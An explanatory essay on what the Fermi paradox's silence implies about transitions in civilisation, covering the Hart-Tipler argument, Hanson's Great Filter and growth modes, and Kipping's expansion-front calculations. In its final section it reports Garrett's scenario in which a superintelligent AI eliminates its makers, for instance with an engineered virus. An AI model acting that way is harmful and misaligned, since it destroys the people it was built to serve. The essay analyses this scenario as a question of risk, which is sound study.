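# What the absence of visible alien civilisations implies for models of civilisation-scale transitions

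## The observation and the transitions it might bear on

The Fermi paradox is the mismatch between the size and age of the Galaxy, which seem to leave room for many civilisations, and the lack of any sign of one besides ours. Nobody from elsewhere has taken over Earth, and astronomers have confirmed no alien signal, artefact or large-scale engineering. This silence matters for forecasts of humanity's future as well as for astronomy. Several models of economic and technological history hold that a civilisation like ours can go through a civilisation-scale transition, in which it either becomes far more powerful in a time that is short on cosmic scales or destroys itself. If civilisations elsewhere commonly became this powerful and then spread between the stars, some of them would have had billions of years to reach us.

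### What exactly is missing

The astrophysicist Michael Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, named the first part of the observation "Fact A": no intelligent beings from outer space live on Earth now. Fact A allows for past visitors if none stayed. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, extended the observation to the solar system. Nobody has dismantled Jupiter or the Sun, and we would know if settlers had rebuilt most of the asteroid belt, though we could miss a small colony there.

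The second part is weaker, because it depends on how hard people have looked. Nobody has confirmed a technosignature, which is any remotely observable effect of technology, such as a radio signal or waste heat. But Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Search for Technosignatures* that scientists have barely searched systematically for probes or traces of past visits. They count this as a flaw in Hart's argument. The lack of searching certainly weakens any claim that no probe has ever come here, but it weakens Fact A much less, since nobody would have to search for an alien population that had settled the Earth.

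### Why it came as a surprise

The question goes back to a lunch at Los Alamos, probably in the summer of 1950. *Where Is Everybody?*, by Jones, collects the memories of the three physicists who ate with Enrico Fermi: Emil Konopinski, Edward Teller and Herbert York. On the walk over, they had talked about flying saucers, and Konopinski thought of a New Yorker cartoon in which aliens steal the city's rubbish bins. The cartoon ran on 20 May 1950, which helps Jones to date the lunch. At the table, during a conversation about something else, Fermi asked where everybody was. The others laughed and understood that he meant extraterrestrials. York remembered that Fermi went on to estimate the chances of earthlike planets, of life, of humans and of lasting high technology, and concluded that visitors should have come long ago and many times over. York also recalled some reasons Fermi gave for their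 absence, though he said this memory was hazy: interstellar flight is impossible, or never worth the effort, or technological civilisations do not last long enough. Teller remembered almost none of this. The detailed argument that goes by Fermi's name therefore rests largely on York's memory, and later writers argue with Hart's version of it.

The argument compares the time needed to cross the Galaxy with the Galaxy's age. The Galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so something travelling at 10% of the speed of light crosses it in a million years, and at 1% in 10 million. The Galaxy is about 13 billion years old, long enough for some 1,300 crossings even at the slower speed. Vidal and colleagues also cite an estimate that about 86% of all the stars born in the Galaxy formed before the Sun, which would give other civilisations a long head start. Settlers would stop on the way, and the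 slower estimates in the same review range from 50 million to a billion years, but even a billion years is less than a tenth of the Galaxy's age.

In Hart's scheme, humans send ships to the hundred nearest stars, all within 20 light years, and each colony in time sends out ships of its own. Without pauses between voyages, the frontier moves outward at 10% of light speed and crosses most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years. If colonists wait as long between voyages as the voyages take, it needs about twice that time. Hart rounds the answer up to 2 million years, which is 1/5,000 of the 10 billion years he takes as the Galaxy's age. Anyone who thinks that the others haven't arrived yet must then believe that the first starfaring species took 10 billion years to appear and that ours followed less than 2 million years later. Hart also doesn't find the fuel requirement prohibitive, since a fusion-powered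 ship would need about nine times its own weight in hydrogen to reach 10% of light speed and stop again.

Hart argued that a choice to stay home can explain the absence of aliens only if every civilisation makes it, at every stage of its history. If 90% of civilisations stayed home, the other 10% could still fill the Galaxy. He concluded that ours is probably the first civilisation in it.

Five years later, in "Extraterrestrial Intelligent Beings Do Not Exist", the physicist Frank Tipler replaced the living settlers in the argument with machines. He took up the mathematician John von Neumann's idea of a machine that builds copies of itself, and argued that a wave of such probes would be unstoppable, as Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) recounts. Ornstein (1982) noted in *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, a letter about Tipler's argument, that machines avoid the cost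 and fragility of human crews. Tipler thought that probes with human-level intelligence and the rockets of his own day could cover the Galaxy in under 300 million years.

*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) separates two inferences. The first is that nobody in our Galaxy has ever launched an aggressive self-copying probe, and the second is that no advanced alien species has therefore ever arisen here. Fact A, the absence of aliens on Earth today, and some modest physics largely support the first. The second also requires the premise that an advanced species would launch such a probe, and the time needed to cross the Galaxy is not evidence for that.

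### Four models of a transition

Hart and Tipler said much less about how a civilisation gets from our present state to one that can cross a galaxy. Models of growth address that, and the most definite numbers come from economic history. Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised through 2000) fits a few exponential curves to estimates of world product (the value of everything people produce) over two million years. Each curve is a "growth mode" with a fixed doubling time. A new mode begins as a small, fast-growing sector inside the old economy and eventually outgrows it.

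Hanson combines the curves in two ways. One is to add them up. The other, which he prefers, is a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x and y are the contributions of the old and new modes, and a sets how sharply one replaces the other. The formula is a plain sum when a = 1. The switch is instant when a is very large and slow when a is near zero.

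| Growth mode | Doubling time, CES fit | Doubling time, plain sum |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 230,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years | 860 years |
| Unnamed mode from about 1730 | none | 58 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 15 years |
| Possible next mode | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | 0.05 to 4 years |

The last row is calculated by assuming that the next acceleration will resemble earlier ones. In the CES fit, the farming economy doubled about 250 times as fast as the hunting economy, and the industrial economy about 145 times as fast as the farming economy. Hanson also includes the earlier growth of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled every 34 million years. The hunting economy doubled about 150 times as fast as that. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by each of these factors gives a result close to two weeks.

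The three answers are so close together because of the choice of formula. The plain sum has the same number of free parameters and fits almost as well (an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%), but it allows a next doubling time of anything from under three weeks to four years. The dates are less reliable. By one projection of the CES fit, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996; by another, it comes in 2067, 2075 or 2120. Hanson also tested the CES model on data ending in 1900. It predicted 22-fold growth over the next century, but the world economy grew 37-fold. By the December 2000 version, Hanson writes only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time in days.

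Curves of this kind don't specify a mechanism, but the statistician I. J. Good had already proposed one. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Yudkowsky notes that many people have since questioned this. The doubtful step is the repetition, because the sequence fizzles out if the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than the machines' ability to find them.

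Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* describes an economic version of the same loop. Until about 1880, more output meant more people, more people had more ideas, and those ideas raised output again, so growth sped up. Then people began to have fewer children as output rose, which broke the loop, and growth has been roughly constant since about 1900. AI systems that could stand in for human researchers and workers would restore the loop, because an economy can turn extra output into more AI systems without waiting for children to grow up.

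Self-replicating industry in space is a third route. A machine arrives at an asteroid or a moon, mines it, builds copies of itself and sends them on. Thirty-eight doublings turn one machine into about 275 billion, roughly one for every star in the Galaxy, so travel time limits the spread far more than manufacturing does. *Self-replicating the Hart-Tipler argument against the existence of extraterrestrial intelligence*, a 2019 congress paper, reports work towards 3D-printing whole robotic machines from extraterrestrial material. It argues that this work supports Tipler, because if an ordinary species like ours is already developing the technology, others should have had it long before. But the printing is still in development, and a machine that can print parts cannot necessarily copy itself unattended for millions of years.

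Growth may also end, and on cosmic timescales it must. Business Insider's *Futurist economist predicts permanent slowdown within one million years* quotes Hanson's calculation that a million more years at the last century's rates would multiply the economy by 10^3000, which seems physically impossible. The figure is if anything too low, since growth of 0.7% a year is enough to produce it. When and how growth will stop remains open. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds a slowdown likely, because population growth falls reliably at high levels of development, but adds that machine intelligence might change this if it can replace human labour. Growth could instead end in collapse. A civilisation that collapses leaves ruins at most, and one that levels off early may never leave home. One that levels off only after filling its galaxy is the kind Hart expected to find here.

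### Four claims inside each model

A model of this kind can make up to four separate claims:

1. **Likelihood:** a civilisation at our stage has a good chance of going through the transition.
2. **Speed:** the transition takes weeks, years or centuries once it has begun.
3. **Expansion:** the civilisation that comes out of it, or its machines, spreads between stars or galaxies without stopping of its own accord. It is then an expander.
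4. **Visibility:** someone elsewhere could notice the result.

Good's argument covers only the first two. A civilisation could have an intelligence explosion and never leave its planet. Self-replicating probes would involve expansion, but we might not detect a small probe in the asteroid belt. Hanson's growth curves also end with a richer Earth, and Hanson argues for the rest in *The Great Filter*. Expansion needs only a few willing colonists, and groups that take up unused matter and energy will outnumber groups that don't. Colonists would then rearrange what they found, for instance by surrounding a star with solar collectors, which would alter its light. This argument extrapolates from competition on Earth, so it is weaker if an advanced society can stop its members from competing.

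The silence is almost no evidence about the speed of a transition. An economy that doubles every two weeks and one that doubles every fifteen years would both reach physical limits within a few thousand years, a difference too small to detect when looking back over billions of years. The silence can constrain only the combination of the other three claims and the number of civilisations that ever reach our stage. Likelihood and expansion together give the transition chance, the probability that a civilisation at our stage becomes an expander. This chance could be high and we might still see no expanders, either because few civilisations reach our stage or because expanders are hard to see. The silence alone is therefore not a sufficient argument against explosive growth.

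Astronomers gauge how visible a civilisation would be with a scale that Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964. It grades civilisations by the energy they can use: Type I has the supply of a planet, Type II that of a star and Type III that of a galaxy. Cold Takes' *This Can't Go On* cites an estimate that energy use growing at 2.3% a year would match the output of every star in the Galaxy within 2,500 years. No civilisation could sustain that rate, because light takes 100,000 years to cross the Galaxy and the speed of travel would limit growth long before Type III.

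### The Great Filter

If advanced civilisations would probably expand, and their expansion would be visible, something must make such civilisations rare. Hanson calls this the Great Filter, meaning whatever combination of improbable steps keeps nearly all dead matter from becoming a lasting, expanding civilisation. He divides the path into nine stages: the right star system, a reproducing molecule such as RNA, simple single-celled life, complex cells, sexual reproduction, many-celled life, tool-using animals with big brains, humanity's present state, and a colonisation explosion. As far as anyone can see, nothing around a billion trillion stars has completed all nine, so at least one stage must be much harder than it looks.

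Improbable steps before our stage form an early filter, and those after it form a late one. Our prospects depend on how the improbability is divided between them. Suppose that only one star in 10^21 ever produces a civilisation that expands. If the past steps account for a factor of 10^15, about one in a million civilisations that reach our stage goes on to expand. If they account for the whole 10^21, no improbable steps need remain ahead of us. This is why Hanson regards evidence of life elsewhere as valuable but bad news. It would suggest that the past steps were easier, and so that more of the improbability lies ahead.

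The inference depends on all of Hanson's assumptions about expansion and visibility. Without them, there could be many successful civilisations that nobody has noticed, and no large filter.

### Absence as evidence

Robert Freitas objected that the whole argument is a fallacy. In *There Is No Fermi Paradox* (1985) he points out that "nobody has observed them" does not logically entail "they do not exist". As a point about deduction this is correct, and it disposes of Tipler's title. But evidence can shift probabilities without proving anything, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift. In its odds form the rule is:

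odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if A is true ÷ chance of the evidence if B is true)

Finding no expanders is stronger evidence against their being common if the survey was likely to detect them. As an illustration, suppose someone starts with even odds between expanders being common within range of our telescopes and there being none. If they are common, a good survey has an 80% chance of finding one, and so a 20% chance of finding nothing. If there are none, it is certain to find nothing. An empty survey therefore lowers the odds that expanders are common to one to five, a probability of about 17%. If the survey had only a 5% chance of finding one, the same result would lower the probability from 50% to about 49%.

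Fact A raises a further difficulty, because if an expander had taken over Earth before humans evolved, no humans would be here to record it. Kipping builds this into his model by assuming that transformed regions hold no observers like us. On that assumption, all such observers find their planet untouched, however common expanders are, so the evidence has probability 1 under both hypotheses and does not change the odds. This is a selection effect, because the conditions observers need in order to exist limit what they can observe. It may not cancel the evidence completely, since a universe full of expanders also has fewer planets where observers could exist. It also matters much less for the other half of the silence, the absence of visible expanders elsewhere, because observers on an untouched planet might well see a distant one.

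There are five views of the silence. The most cautious is that expanding civilisations must be scarce, whatever the reason. A second is that the filter is late and the transition itself stops civilisations. A third is that intelligence is so rare that we should expect an empty sky, which therefore tells us little about what becomes of civilisations like ours. A fourth, the grabby aliens model from Hanson and colleagues, is that expanding civilisations exist but are far away and advance so fast that we would see little of them before they arrived. The fifth is that transitions may be common but leave little to see, because the civilisations that go through them stay small, stay at home or emit nothing our instruments can detect.

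## How silence limits the number of expanding civilisations

The most cautious of the five views is only that expanding civilisations must be scarce, and it leaves open why none has reached us. One that started anywhere in a very large region, at almost any time in the last several billion years, should have arrived by now. The larger that region is, the scarcer expanding civilisations must be.

### From one galaxy to all of them

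Hart sorted the possible explanations of an unsettled Earth into four kinds: interstellar travel is impractical, other civilisations chose not to come, they haven't had time, or they came and left. His travel times rule out the third. He argued that the fourth is not enough, because a visit 50 million years ago would not explain why nobody has come and stayed since. He also did not think settlers could overlook the Sun by accident. If one neighbouring colony ignored it, he expected another to send an expedition within a few thousand years.

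Tipler (1981), in *Els éssers intel·ligents extraterrestres no existeixen*, a Catalan translation of his 1980 paper, explained how machines could do the settlers' work cheaply. The first probe would travel at 0.03% of light speed, which Tipler thought chemical rockets could achieve with help from the gravity of Jupiter and the Sun. After more than 10,000 years, it would reach a nearby star, mine the local asteroids, copy itself and build much faster probes. The home civilisation would therefore pay only for the first launch, which Tipler estimated would cost about 3 billion dollars, a tenth of the cost of the Apollo programme. He thought humanity lacked only a computer intelligent enough to run the probe's factory.

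The pace of the wave depends on the flight time between neighbouring stars and the time needed to build the next probes. If stars are 5 light years apart, probes travel at 5% of light speed and construction takes a century, each hop takes 200 years and the wave crosses the Galaxy in 4 million years.

In *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007), Tipler assumes outright that an intelligent species will inevitably spread beyond its planet and, once it has begun, never stop. That is a very strong claim, and the argument requires only that one species in the Galaxy began early enough and that some of its machines or descendants kept spreading.

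Hart and Tipler worked out travel times within a single galaxy, while Hanson considered everywhere from which an expansion could have reached us. If life arose only once per galaxy, that would answer Hart's question, but it wouldn't explain why no expansion has arrived from other galaxies. Hanson adds up, over all distances, the chance that an expansion began early enough to reach us at nearly the speed of light. Since none has arrived, the expected number of arrivals cannot be much more than one. Dividing by the number of stars in the visible universe gives an upper limit of about 10^-22 on the chance that any one star produces such an expansion.

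### Counting the arrivals

Kipping's cosmological model makes a similar calculation for any speed of travel. It assumes that galaxies are spread evenly through space, that each has the same small chance per year of producing an expander, and that each expander sends out a spherical front that permanently transforms every galaxy it reaches. The simplest case is a static universe, where the distances between galaxies stay fixed. Let n be the number of galaxies per unit of volume, λ the rate at which an average galaxy produces expanders, u the speed of the front, and T the time since expanders first became possible. The aim is to find f, the fraction of galaxies that the fronts have transformed by now.

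1. In each unit of volume, expanders originate at a rate of nλ.
2. An expander that originated s years ago now has a front of radius us. To have reached our galaxy, it must have started inside a sphere of that radius around us, which has a volume of (4π/3)u³s³.
3. Multiplying the two gives the expected number of fronts that started during a short interval ds, s years ago, and have already reached us: (4π/3) n λ u³ s³ ds.
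4. Adding up all the starting times from s = 0 to s = T turns s³ into T⁴/4. The expected number of arrivals is therefore X = (π/3) n λ u³ T⁴.
5. If expanders originate independently of one another, the number of arrivals follows a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of no arrival at all is e^(−X). The filled fraction is the rest: f = 1 − e^(−X).

Kipping also adds λT to X to account for the chance that our own galaxy produces an expander. This term hardly matters if a front can reach many galaxies. The expected number of arrivals depends much more on time and speed than on how often expanders arise. Doubling λ doubles X, but doubling the speed multiplies it by eight, and doubling the available time multiplies it by sixteen.

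Kipping assumes a density of galaxies equivalent to one for every cube of space 15 million light years on a side. A front that left 9.3 billion years ago at a tenth of light speed would now have a radius of 930 million light years and would have swept over almost a million galaxies. Later fronts are smaller, so the average over all starting times is a quarter of that, or about 240,000. Half of all galaxies are filled when X reaches 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2). So in a static universe, one expander for every 350,000 galaxies, over the whole 9.3 billion years, would be enough to fill half of them.

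Hanson's integral gives the same expression for X if expanders originate at a constant rate and travel at the speed of light. Kipping shows that the filled fraction in Jay Olson's more elaborate 2015 cosmological model also has this form. This agreement confirms only the mathematics, because all three models assume that expanders start independently and that nothing stops them afterwards.

### What cosmic expansion changes

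The real universe has been stretching while the fronts travel. Let a(t) be the distance between galaxies at time t as a fraction of the distance today. In a short time dt a front covers a distance u dt, and by now that distance has stretched to u dt / a(t). The radius of the sphere in step 2, in today's distances, is therefore the sum of these pieces from the moment of origin to the present:

radius = ∫ u dt / a(t)

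The remaining steps are the same, except that a computer has to do the last integral.

Cosmic expansion makes the universe easier to fill than a static universe with today's density of galaxies, which is the density used in the formula. When the universe was 4.5 billion years old, galaxies were only about 41% as far apart as they are now, so a light year travelled then has since stretched to nearly two and a half. In Kipping's model, one expander per million galaxies is therefore enough to fill half the universe, while the static formula requires one per 350,000. Kipping describes expansion as a drag on slow fronts, which is true in comparison with a universe that had kept its early, closer spacing. Expansion also makes X grow more slowly with time, as T² instead of T⁴ in a universe that contains only matter and where expanders are possible from the start.

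The result depends on when the first expanders could have appeared. For a late start, Kipping takes the oldest known systems of small, probably rocky planets, such as the five-planet system Kepler-444, which formed when the universe was about 2.8 billion years old. He adds the 4.5 billion years that Earth needed to produce us, which gives 7.3 billion years after the Big Bang. For an early start, he uses 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, because Kepler-444 is unlikely to be the oldest such system and humans are unlikely to have evolved the fastest.

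If civilisations expand at a tenth of the speed of light and start late, they fill half the universe if one galaxy in 240,000 has ever produced an expanding civilisation. If they start early, one in a million is enough. At nearly the speed of light, one galaxy in a billion is enough, or about one star in 10^20. This limit is looser than Hanson's one in 10^22, partly because Kipping allows no expanding civilisations in the first 4.5 billion years.

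A half-filled universe would be consistent with everything we observe, since we could live in the unfilled half. But if expanders arise ten times as often as half-filling requires, only one galaxy in a thousand is still untouched, and if they arise a tenth as often, 93% are untouched. Guesses about how common civilisations are differ by far more than this hundredfold range, so most of them imply either an almost empty universe or an almost full one. The limit is sharp in this sense, but it assumes that ours is a typical galaxy, which is doubtful if filled galaxies contain no one who could make the same observation. Observing other galaxies might not settle the matter either. Olson (2018), in *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope*, finds conditions under which a substantial part of the universe is already full but no civilisation is visible beyond the Milky Way.

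Kipping's step from one galaxy to all of them also requires machines that can survive very long trips. At the density he uses, galaxies are typically about 15 million light years apart, though they cluster and many gaps are shorter. A probe travelling at 0.1c would spend about 150 million years in nearly empty space, with nothing to mine for repairs, and would then have to start a factory. The first probes in Tipler's plan would be too slow. At 0.03% of light speed, they would have travelled less than 3 million light years, roughly the distance to the nearest large galaxy, in 9.3 billion years. Anyone who doubts that machines can cross these gaps can use only Hart and Tipler's limit, which applies only to the Milky Way and is far weaker.

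### A limit on a product

The rate λ combines two unknowns: the number of civilisations that reach our stage in an average galaxy, over the whole period in which expanders are possible, and the transition chance. Their product is the number of expanders per galaxy, and the silence can limit only this product. The table shows the transition chance at which expanders would fill half the universe.

| Fronts and first origins | Expanders needed to half-fill the universe | Transition chance, with one civilisation at our stage per galaxy | Transition chance, with one per million galaxies |
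|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1c, late start | 1 per 240,000 galaxies | 1 in 240,000 | any: even certainty fills less than half |
| 0.1c, early start | 1 per million galaxies | 1 in a million | about 1 |
| Near c, early start | 1 per billion galaxies | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 |

In the middle row, where every galaxy has produced one civilisation like ours, a transition chance of one in a million is enough to fill half the universe, and a chance of one in a thousand would fill practically all of it. But if only one galaxy in a million has ever produced such a civilisation, half the universe would still be empty even if every one of them had become an expander.

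Someone who gives humanity a 10% chance of becoming an expander, and thinks our chances typical, can therefore keep that estimate despite the silence, but only by believing that there is no more than about one civilisation at our stage per 100,000 galaxies. That belief is coherent if the evolution of intelligence involves several very improbable steps. Someone who expects a thousand such civilisations in each galaxy has to put the transition chance at around one in a billion. The silence is consistent with both views, but it rules out the popular view that the Galaxy is full of civilisations like ours and that each has a realistic prospect of expanding to the stars.

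### Why the length of the transition drops out

Suppose a civilisation needs D years to get from our stage to its first interstellar launch. If it reached our stage s years ago, its front has been travelling for only s − D years, so T⁴ in the static formula becomes (T − D)⁴.

With T at 10 billion years, a 10,000-year transition lowers the expected number of arrivals by four parts in a million, and a one-year transition lowers it by four parts in ten billion. The difference is too small to measure. The transition would have to last about 25 million years to change X by 1%. Kipping ignores the delay and treats even the filling of a whole galaxy as instantaneous.

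Fast and slow transitions therefore lead to the same prediction if they are equally likely to produce an expander. If fast transitions go wrong more often, the formula reflects this in the transition chance, not in D. The speed of the fronts is a separate quantity, and it has a large effect because it is cubed.

### Slow settlers and short lives

Many objections to Hart and Tipler are reasons to think that the transition chance is low. A civilisation whose expansion stalls on its own is by definition not an expander. Showing that expansion usually stalls therefore explains how the universe stays within Kipping's limit, but does not refute the limit.

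The best-known reply came from the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman in the early 1980s. *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues, 2019) recounts their argument that a civilisation can last only if its population grows slowly, and that a slowly growing population will hardly settle other systems. Under these assumptions, a wave of settlement would take about the age of the Galaxy, or longer, to fill it. Sagan and Newman also thought that any civilisation would eventually lose interest in colonising. They calculated that if the colonising phase lasts less than 3 million years, we should not expect anyone to have colonised Earth, and they thought a longer phase implausible.

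These two assumptions depend on each other. A short phase of expansion keeps settlers from reaching Earth only if they also spread very slowly. At Hart's pace, they would cross most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years, well within a phase of 3 million years. Eric Jones ran simulations in which population growth drives settlement, and his front moved at 6% of the speed of the ships. With ships at a tenth of light speed, that front would still cross the Galaxy in about 17 million years. Sagan and Newman's argument therefore depends mostly on the low growth rates they chose. In 2014, Jason Wright and colleagues rejected the premise that population growth drives settlement, because emigration to other stars would not relieve crowding at home, and crowding doesn't explain most human migrations either.

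Fewer civilisations could fill the Galaxy if each lasted longer. *A joint analysis of the Drake equation and the Fermi paradox* (2013) maps the combinations of number and lifetime at which spacefaring civilisations would together fill the Galaxy. In all other combinations, they are too rare or too short-lived for their absence from Earth to be puzzling. According to the analysis, the paradox is well founded only if there are at least 100 civilisations and their spacefaring phases last long enough to fill the Galaxy at 1% of light speed.

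In a separate answer to Tipler, Sagan and Newman said they thought self-replicating probes were so dangerous and hard to control that nobody would build them. They also suggested that some civilisations would build predators to hunt such machines down. Kipping cites 2019 work by Duncan Forgan, which found that predators generally don't reduce the number of probes by much. The danger is a good reason for caution, but the argument works only if every civilisation is cautious, because a single careless launch in the Galaxy's history is enough to start the wave.

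### Must everyone behave alike?

That last point is a case of Hart's objection that a choice to stay home can explain the silence only if every civilisation makes it and sticks to it. Wright and colleagues call overlooking this the "monocultural fallacy".

The strength of the objection depends on how many civilisations there are. Suppose each independently has a 90% chance of staying at home for ever. With 10,000 civilisations in the Galaxy, the chance that all of them stay is about 1 in 10^458. With ten, it is 35%. A lack of interest in travel can therefore plausibly explain the silence only if the Galaxy has few civilisations. Even then, it is not enough to explain silence across the whole universe, because ten civilisations per galaxy add up to a very large number.

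It also matters whether civilisations fail to expand for separate reasons or a shared one. If interstellar travel is impossible, they need not all have made the same choice, because the same physics stops them all. Sagan and Newman proposed another common cause. They argued that a civilisation with nuclear weapons either destroys itself or learns to "live with other groups in mutual respect", and that the ones that learn this also lose their taste for expansion.

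Hanson replies that they give no reason to expect this to happen nearly as reliably as their argument requires. He knows of no correlation between a group's readiness to colonise and its readiness to fight, apart from the tendency of powerful groups to do more of both. If a crisis did eliminate the would-be colonists, he would expect variation and competition to produce new ones. To prevent that, a world government would have to control births, economic growth and even the spread of ideas.

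Hanson also considers the possibility that only one civilisation in a million gets past nuclear war or ecological collapse. He thinks this possible but unlikely, and says it would still leave most of the filter unexplained. That holds if one starts from 10^22 stars, as he does. But if there is only one civilisation at our stage per galaxy and the survivors expand at 0.1c, a survival rate of one in a million is already low enough to reach Kipping's half-filling point.

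### Pockets that nobody settles

Landis (1998), in *The Fermi Paradox*, proposed a mechanism that allows civilisations to differ, based on percolation theory, the mathematics of how a fluid seeps through a porous solid. In the model, as Wiley (2011) describes it in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, each new colony either founds others, with probability P, or never sends out another ship. Landis argued for about five reachable neighbours per colony and set P at one third. If P is below a critical value, expansion ends because the colonies still willing to expand are eventually surrounded by colonies that have stopped. Above that value, expansion can continue indefinitely but leaves empty pockets, and Earth might be in one of them.

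The size of the pockets depends heavily on how many neighbours each site has. In Landis's example, a cubic grid, each site has six neighbours and the critical value is about 0.31, so his value of one third is only just above it. Pockets are small when the value is far above critical. *Quantifying the Fermi paradox in the local Solar neighborhood* (2014) describes a model by Hair and Hedman that also allows colonisation along the grid's diagonals, which gives each site up to 26 neighbours. The largest pocket they found was about 30 light years across. A passage in Centauri Dreams' *New Models of Galactic Expansion* (2012) concludes that Earth, after a century of radio broadcasts, could hardly go unnoticed in a pocket of that size. The 2014 paper, which applies percolation to the stars near the Sun, leaves open whether pockets can explain our situation.

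Percolation is an even weaker explanation if the colonisers are machines. *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) points out that each outpost would send out rather more than five probes, and that outposts in contact with one another could send more when they learned of an unexplored region. As a rough rule, an expansion is certain to die out only if each colony founds, on average, less than one colony that goes on to found others. With a hundred targets per colony, P would have to be below about 1%. Wiley calls percolation a tantalising explanation but says that reasonable extensions of the model change its behaviour completely.

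### Moving stars and dying settlements

Nearly all these simulations kept the stars in fixed positions, but real stars drift past one another, at about 30 km/s in our neighbourhood, and carry any settlements with them. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues included this motion in a model in which ships have a limited range and only some systems are fit to settle. They call the shortage of good worlds the Aurora effect, after Kim Stanley Robinson's novel about a planet that looks habitable but that people can't settle.

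If stars were fixed and ships had a range of 10 light years, settlers could get stuck if fewer than about 38% of systems were suitable. Because stars move, settlers only have to wait until a suitable system drifts into range. The fastest stars would carry settlements outward at about 100 km/s, so the frontier would cross the Galaxy in at most 300 million years, whatever the range and speed of the ships and however few systems are suitable. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues compared their formula with simulations of 10,000 suitable systems and found that it reproduced most of the simulated behaviour. Hart's point about travel time therefore still holds even if ships are slow and short-range.

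His conclusion may not hold, because settlements can die out. Once the frontier has passed, the Galaxy reaches a balance in which settlements die out about as often as new ones are founded. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues find a range of conditions in which some suitable systems are empty at any given time. Where suitable worlds happen to be concentrated, long-lived clusters of settlement form, with large unsettled regions between them. Earth could lie in such a region today. Settlers could also have lived here in the distant past without our knowing. After long enough, their only traces would be chemical and isotopic anomalies in the rock, and nobody has yet done the experiments that would distinguish those from natural ones.

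Unlike the earlier objections, this one weakens the limit itself. Kipping's exponential assumes that a filled galaxy has no untouched planets. If settlers instead left a tenth of a galaxy's habitable planets alone, the chance that a planet like ours is untouched could not fall below 10%, however many expanders there had been. Our untouched planet would then shift the odds against them by at most a factor of ten, so the silence would be poor evidence against a Galaxy full of settlers.

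Whether expanders would leave such gaps depends on whether they are living beings or machines. Living settlers need suitable worlds, and their colonies may well die out. Kipping suspects that the Aurora effect matters much less for machines, which in Tipler's plan can build what they need from asteroids and comets in almost any system. Hanson expects that if disaster empties an old colony, others will soon try to resettle it. The Earth could stay untouched among expanders of that kind only if they left it alone for billions of years.

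## The view that the transition itself stops civilisations

The silence limits only the number of civilisations multiplied by the fraction that become expanders, so the Galaxy could have produced many civilisations like ours as long as practically none of them became an expander. On this view the filter is late, and it is the transition itself. The technology or growth that could carry a civilisation to the stars destroys it first, or forces it to stop growing. This would have to happen to practically every civilisation that got that far, and the models in this family explain how a civilisation could be stopped much better than they explain why almost none would escape.

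### Superintelligence before settlement

In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024), the astronomer Michael Garrett argues that AI advances faster than space settlement. Progress in AI depends mostly on data and computation, and AI can in principle improve itself, whereas settling another planet takes energy, materials and a way to keep people alive in a hostile place. Some forecasters expect machines to overtake human intelligence within a few decades, but a self-sustaining settlement beyond Earth may take many decades or centuries. Garrett expects AI to come first everywhere, so every technical civilisation would meet artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far surpasses its makers, while all its members still live on one planet.

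Garrett describes two ways this could end badly. Rival groups may turn AI into a weapon well before it is superintelligent, and the speed of its decisions could escalate a conflict into a nuclear war that destroys both the AI and its makers. Or an ASI may come to regard living beings as a nuisance that uses energy and space, and get rid of them, for instance with an engineered virus. Garrett thinks a species settled on several worlds would be safer, because if a disaster struck one world, the others could survive and learn from it.

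That protection is more convincing against a war or a virus than against an ASI. Garrett himself says a machine civilisation would be especially well suited to space travel, so a hostile one could presumably follow its makers to their other planets.

### What short lives do to the Drake estimate

Garrett puts the lifetime of a technical civilisation at roughly 100 to 200 years. He has not measured this figure. It follows from his assumption that the catastrophe comes before settlement does. He then enters it into the Drake equation, which estimates how many civilisations in the Galaxy are transmitting radio signals at any one time:

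N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × ft × L

R is the number of stars that form each year, fp the fraction of stars with planets, and ne the number of planets per system that could support life. The next three terms are the fractions of those planets on which life begins, intelligence evolves and a technical civilisation develops. L is the average number of years such a civilisation transmits. Garrett sets the product of the three astronomical terms at 0.1 and, following optimistic astronomers, the product of the three biological terms at 0.1 too. That gives N = 0.01 × L, so a lifetime of 100 to 200 years means one or two civilisations in the Galaxy, possibly including ours. Radio searches would then very likely find nothing.

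But N counts only the civilisations that exist at the same time, while Hart's argument concerns all those that have ever existed. On Garrett's numbers, a new civilisation appears every century. If that rate had held for the 9.3 billion years in which Kipping's early-start model allows expanders, the Galaxy would have produced about 93 million civilisations. If none of them has filled it, the chance that a civilisation becomes an expander must be no more than about one in 93 million. If other galaxies are similar, and expansion fronts cross between them at a tenth of light speed, Kipping's half-filling point corresponds to a chance of about one in 100 trillion.

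A few very long-lived civilisations can also greatly raise the average lifetime. Suppose that civilisations last 150 years on average, except for one in a million that survives the transition and transmits for a billion years. The average rises to about 1,150 years and N to between 11 and 12, and most of the civilisations transmitting at any moment are long-lived survivors. Garrett's estimate of one or two therefore holds only if survivors are even rarer than this.

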